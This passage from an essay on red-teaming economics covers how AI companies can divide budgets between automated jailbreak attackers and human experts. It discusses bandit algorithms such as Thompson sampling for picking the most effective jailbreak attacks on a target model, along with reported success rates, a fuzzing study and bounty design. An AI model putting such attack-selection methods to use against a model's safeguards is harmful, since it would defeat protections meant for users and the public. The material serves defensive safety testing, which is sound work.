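The company should divide its spending so that the last dollar spent on each method buys equal value. If the first dollar on one method would buy less than the last dollar on the other, the company should spend only on the other. This rule assumes that returns shrink as spending grows, so it can mislead when a method has a large start-up cost. For example, the company may find nothing after spending its first million dollars on training an attacker like GPT-Red, then find a great deal after spending the next million.

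Suppose automation finds 8 × ln(1 + *x*/10) flaws for *x* thousand dollars, and experts find 0.2 flaws per thousand dollars. Suppose also that all flaws are equally valuable and the two methods never find the same one. Each flaw the experts find costs $5,000. Automation's first flaw is much cheaper, but after *x* thousand dollars the next one costs about (10 + *x*)/8 thousand dollars. That cost reaches $5,000 when *x* is 30, so a company with $100,000 would find the most flaws by spending $30,000 on automation and $70,000 on experts.

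| Automation | Experts | Flaws found | Flaws found if experts are half as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100,000 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| $10,000 | $90,000 | 23.5 | 14.5 |
| $30,000 | $70,000 | 25.1 | 18.1 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | 24.3 | 19.3 |
| $70,000 | $30,000 | 22.6 | 19.6 |
| $100,000 | $0 | 19.2 | 19.2 |

If the experts are half as productive, automation's best share rises from $30,000 to $70,000. A company that didn't know which case it was in could split the money equally and come within one flaw of the best result either way, so avoiding the extremes matters more here than finding the exact optimum.

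The best split also depends on the size of the budget. With these numbers, a company should spend its first $30,000 on automation and anything beyond that on experts. Automation would then take all of a budget under $30,000 but only 3% of a $1 million budget, so a small firm should not copy the proportions of a large AI company. The million-dollar case assumes that experts never run out of flaws to find, but real experts would find fewer as they went on.

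Overlap between the flaws that experts and automation find has the same effect as lower productivity. If automation would have found half of the experts' flaws anyway, the experts add only 0.1 new flaws per thousand dollars. Such overlap could easily happen, since FAR.AI's expert had a far higher hit rate than random search but succeeded in mostly the same places. Differences in severity can matter even more. If each flaw the experts find is worth three found by automation, the best amount to spend on automation falls to about $3,300.

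### Learning the split from results

Nobody knows these curves in advance. A company can spend its budget in installments and compare how many new flaws each method found per dollar in the latest installment, but luck makes the comparison unreliable. In the example, $10,000 of expert time finds two flaws on average, but about 14% of the time it finds none. A company that stopped using experts after one installment with no finds might therefore be dropping the better method.

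Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. Each pull earns money and provides information, so the gambler has to balance playing the best machine so far against trying the others. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) used bandit algorithms to choose among 70 known attacks on 15 open models.

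One of their algorithms, *Thompson sampling*, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each attack. Before each attempt, it draws a random value from every range and uses the attack with the highest value. An attack with few tries has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest value and is tried again. As results accumulate, the ranges narrow and the algorithm chooses the better attacks more often.

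With one attempt per request, Thompson sampling gave a 37% gain in success rate over choosing attacks at random. It also came close to a method that tries all 70 attacks on every practice request, which takes 70 times as many attempts. When Shukla and colleagues tested both on subjects that hadn't come up in practice, Thompson sampling succeeded on 84.6% of requests and the exhaustive method on 86.2%.

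Learning which attacks worked on the target model also helped, because models had different weaknesses. On one of OpenAI's open models, Thompson sampling succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 6% for an attack that was among the best across all the models. A company that allocated its budget using another company's results could similarly spend it on attacks that work poorly on its own model.

But the algorithms need enough attempts to learn from. Most did much worse when they started with no earlier results on the 1,239 test requests, which allow only about 18 tries for each attack. A company choosing between automation and experts has fewer options to compare, but it may also have only 10 or 20 installments of its budget to allocate. Shukla and colleagues did little testing on closed models. They also ignored differences in cost between attacks, so their results are most relevant to automated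 tests that cost about the same per attempt.

A red team would also need to change what the algorithm counts as a reward. Suppose one attack works half the time but always exposes the same flaw, while another works 2% of the time but exposes a new flaw each time. After 100 attempts with each, the first will have succeeded about 50 times and found one flaw, while the second will have succeeded about twice and found two. An algorithm that counts successes will keep choosing the first attack. One that counts new flaws per dollar, weighted by severity, would do better, but it would also have to account for each attack finding fewer new flaws as fewer remain.

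### Many targets or a few

A team must also decide how many targets to divide its time among. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* (Nosco, Marrero and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways to search ordinary software for vulnerabilities. In a *depth-first* search, a team picks a few important programs and studies them closely. In a *breadth-first* search, it does the minimum needed to start a fuzzer on each of many programs, and spends more time on a program only after seeing the results.

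The breadth-first strategy divides the work by skill. Novices take programs from a long list and try to get a fuzzer running on each. If they get stuck, they write down what they learned, pass the program to someone more experienced and move on. The most skilled people work only on programs that are especially important or that everyone else got stuck on, and they start with the others' notes.

Twelve people from US Cyber Command, the military's cyber operations organization, took part in the experiment in November 2019. The researchers divided them into two teams of six with similar experience and gave everyone a class on the fuzzer AFL. The targets came from a four-year-old version of OpenWrt, an operating system for internet routers. For the depth-first search, each team had two programs that accept network connections by default. For the breadth-first search, each team could choose from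 about 1,000 others, and its leader encouraged people to give up on a target quickly. Each team spent four working days on each strategy, and the teams used the strategies in opposite orders so that practice wouldn't favor either one.

The teams mainly produced *harnesses*, small programs that feed a fuzzer's inputs into part of a target. The researchers then ran every harness three times, for 24 hours each, and used an automated tool to count distinct bugs.

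| Team and strategy | Harnesses built | Bugs found in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Team A, depth-first | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Team A, breadth-first | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
| Team B, breadth-first | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |
| Team B, depth-first | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |

The breadth-first searches found about 11 times as many bugs as the depth-first searches, because the teams built about five times as many harnesses and each harness found about twice as many bugs. Both breadth-first searches, but neither depth-first search, found bugs that let a program write outside its assigned memory, which attackers can often exploit. Nosco and colleagues didn't score the bugs for severity, so the difference in value could be larger or smaller than the difference in numbers.

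The researchers had decided to accept only results with a p-value below 0.020, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time. Comparing three breadth-first runs with three depth-first runs gave p-values between 0.032 and 0.038, which missed the threshold. Every breadth-first run beat every depth-first run, but the test could hardly have given a lower p-value with so few runs. Combining both teams' runs gave a p-value of 0.002. Because the runs repeated the same harnesses, this mainly rules out luck in the fuzzing. It is much weaker evidence that other teams would get the same result, since there were only two teams.

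The targets weren't equally difficult either. A thousand programs contain more bugs than two, and the two depth-first programs took more skill to analyze. Nosco and colleagues accept this and reply that it is the point of their strategy, because there are easier ways to find bugs than committing to one hard program. That is a good reply for someone who wants bugs in any part of a router, but it doesn't help someone who has to secure one particular program. Two of the researchers, who already favored the breadth-first strategy, also led the teams, although they tried not to let their preference affect the work.

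An AI company can apply the breadth-first strategy to a single model by treating each combination of subject, language and tool as a separate target, and running a cheap automated attack on all of them before assigning an expert to any. All participants in the experiment found it easier for novices to contribute under this strategy, so it may also suit a company with few experts. But nobody has repeated the experiment on AI models, where one technique can work across many subjects, so the targets are less separate.

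### Automation first, then experts

Nosco and colleagues recommend bringing in experienced people only after novices have tried and failed with automation. An AI company could similarly run its automated attackers first and give experts whatever those attackers fail to break. In the worked example, this order is right for any budget because automation finds the cheapest flaws. It also keeps experts from spending a morning on a jailbreak that a $100 search would have found.

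One objection to running automation first is that it needs experts' ideas to work with. Ahmad and colleagues describe people writing the first prompts by hand and programs then generating many more from them. If a company always ran automation first, it would be testing each new model with prompts based on older ideas.

The company can avoid this by paying for a little expert time at the start and more at the end. Suppose a week of an expert's time costs $5,000 and produces one new technique, which automation then uses to find four flaws for $500 each. The four flaws cost $7,000 in total, or $1,750 each, compared with the $5,000 each that the experts in the worked example charge for finding flaws themselves.

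A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as surviving. If automation breaks a model's chemical weapons safeguards but not its biological ones, the company might send all its experts to the biological ones. The chemical safeguards could still have a worse flaw of a kind that automation can't find. Experts therefore need to know which techniques the programs tried, as well as where they succeeded. It also makes sense to leave some expert time, perhaps a fifth, unassigned. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 never asked for harmful code, probably because nobody had mentioned it.

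The order matters less for a well-defended model such as Fable 5. All of FAR.AI's combinations failed on it, so experts brought in afterward would still have had all the work to do.

Companies sometimes use experts and automation together rather than in sequence. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a security exercise in which researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, will work with OpenAI's staff and use its models to attack the company's systems. The exercise concerns ordinary security, not jailbreaks. Working together lets experts redirect the automation as soon as they have an idea, but they may also spend time on flaws that a program would have found overnight.

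### Paying for new kinds of flaw

A company that pays outsiders for each flaw they find will get many similar ones, so it may do better to pay only for new kinds. Jailbreak bounties already partly do this by paying more for prompts that work on many questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the same top reward but asked only five questions and no longer set a fixed prize for using several prompts.

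In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 and made the program permanent, though people must still apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic has also raised its top reward. If finding a universal jailbreak takes about 1,500 hours, as it seems to have for one of Anthropic's earlier systems, OpenAI's new reward pays about $33 an hour, up from about $17. OpenAI's system may be easier or harder to break, but rewards have to rise as defenses improve if companies want skilled people to keep trying.

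Rewards for ordinary security flaws are larger. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional critical one. OpenAI also has to consider what it can do with a report, so the higher reward doesn't necessarily mean it considers jailbreaks less serious. In 2023 it excluded model safety from its bounty. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes its explanation that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI has since changed its mind about universal jailbreaks in biology, but it still wants reports of flaws outside the listed categories of its public safety bounty to include "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

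A universal jailbreak may be only a slight variation on an old one, though, and a new kind of attack may at first work on only one question. Paying only the first person to succeed discourages people from looking for a second jailbreak. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, someone who found a second, completely different universal jailbreak could receive at most a smaller, discretionary award, even though the company would need to fix both.

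Contests that reward the number of successes do worse. With a fixed fee for each success, the entrant with 63 nearly identical attacks would have earned 63 fees for one idea.

The main practical objection to paying for novelty is that people will argue about what is new. A company could settle most cases by fixing the first reported flaw and then trying the second reported attack on the repaired system. If the attack still works, it counts as new. A fix that blocked only one exact wording would make every rewording count as new, but the company would have to pay for each one, which gives it a reason to fix flaws more thoroughly.

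Duplicate reports are useful too. If five people independently report the same jailbreak in one week, attackers have probably found it as well, and the company should raise its estimate of *a*. Hunters who get nothing for duplicates may stop reporting them, so a small payment, such as $200, could be worthwhile. A larger payment would tempt people to share a jailbreak with friends and report it several times.

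Once a company has one good example of an attack, an automated attacker can usually produce hundreds of variations for much less than a bounty would cost. This weakens another argument some people make for volume, that companies need many examples of each attack to train their filters.

A company that paid for novelty alone would get harmless curiosities, so rewards also need to depend on severity. Anthropic's scale gives a jailbreak that takes months of specialist work a lower severity score than an equally powerful one that anyone could find, so rewards based on the total score would pay less for work that only experts can do. A company could instead base rewards on how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do and for how many tasks, and use the total score to decide how quickly to fix it.

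### Money for checking and fixing

In the worked example, a company that spends its whole $100,000 on searching finds 25 flaws and has no money left to fix them. If checking and fixing each flaw costs $2,000, a flaw that experts find costs $7,000 in total. The company should still spend $30,000 on automation, because the extra $2,000 is the same for both methods. Of the remaining $70,000, about $34,000 goes to experts and about $36,000 to checking and fixing. The company then finds and fixes about 18 flaws, which prevents more harm than finding 25 and fixing none.

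The best split changes if one method's findings cost more to check. Suppose automation produces so many false alarms that checking and fixing each real flaw it finds costs $4,000. Automation is then worth using only until its next flaw costs $3,000 to find, so its share of the budget falls from $30,000 to $14,000. Nosco and colleagues ran into this problem when one program produced thousands of crashes. They concluded that they still needed a good way to sort through the results while continuing to search.

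It doesn't matter which department pays for repairs, as long as someone can do the work. Moving money from search to repairs may leave some flaws undiscovered, but if engineers can repair only ten flaws a month, finding 25 a month creates a growing list of known weaknesses that is dangerous if it leaks.

Finding flaws without fixing them makes sense in one situation, when a company is deciding whether to release a model and can use the results to delay the release or limit who gets access. The company needs to know how serious the worst flaws are and how easy they are to find, and a long list of lesser ones adds little.

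For a weakly defended model such as Grok 4.5, almost all of the money should go to repairs. New jailbreaks cost so little to find that a better filter would probably be worth more than another hundred examples.

Repairs take engineers' time, and they can also block more harmless requests, as Anthropic's fix for the Amazon technique did with coding requests. Suppose a fix would prevent $100,000 of harm a year but block 50,000 harmless requests, each worth $3 to the person who made it. The fix would cost users $150,000, so the company should look for a more precise one or accept the risk. It should also keep some of its automation budget until after the repair, to check that the fix works against rewordings and hasn't opened a new gap.

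Part of the cost doesn't depend on how many flaws turn up. Anthropic is setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and promises to begin deploying preliminary defenses as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. Keeping even one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees. A large AI company can afford that, but a small one may have to rely on quickly switching off the affected feature until someone can repair it.
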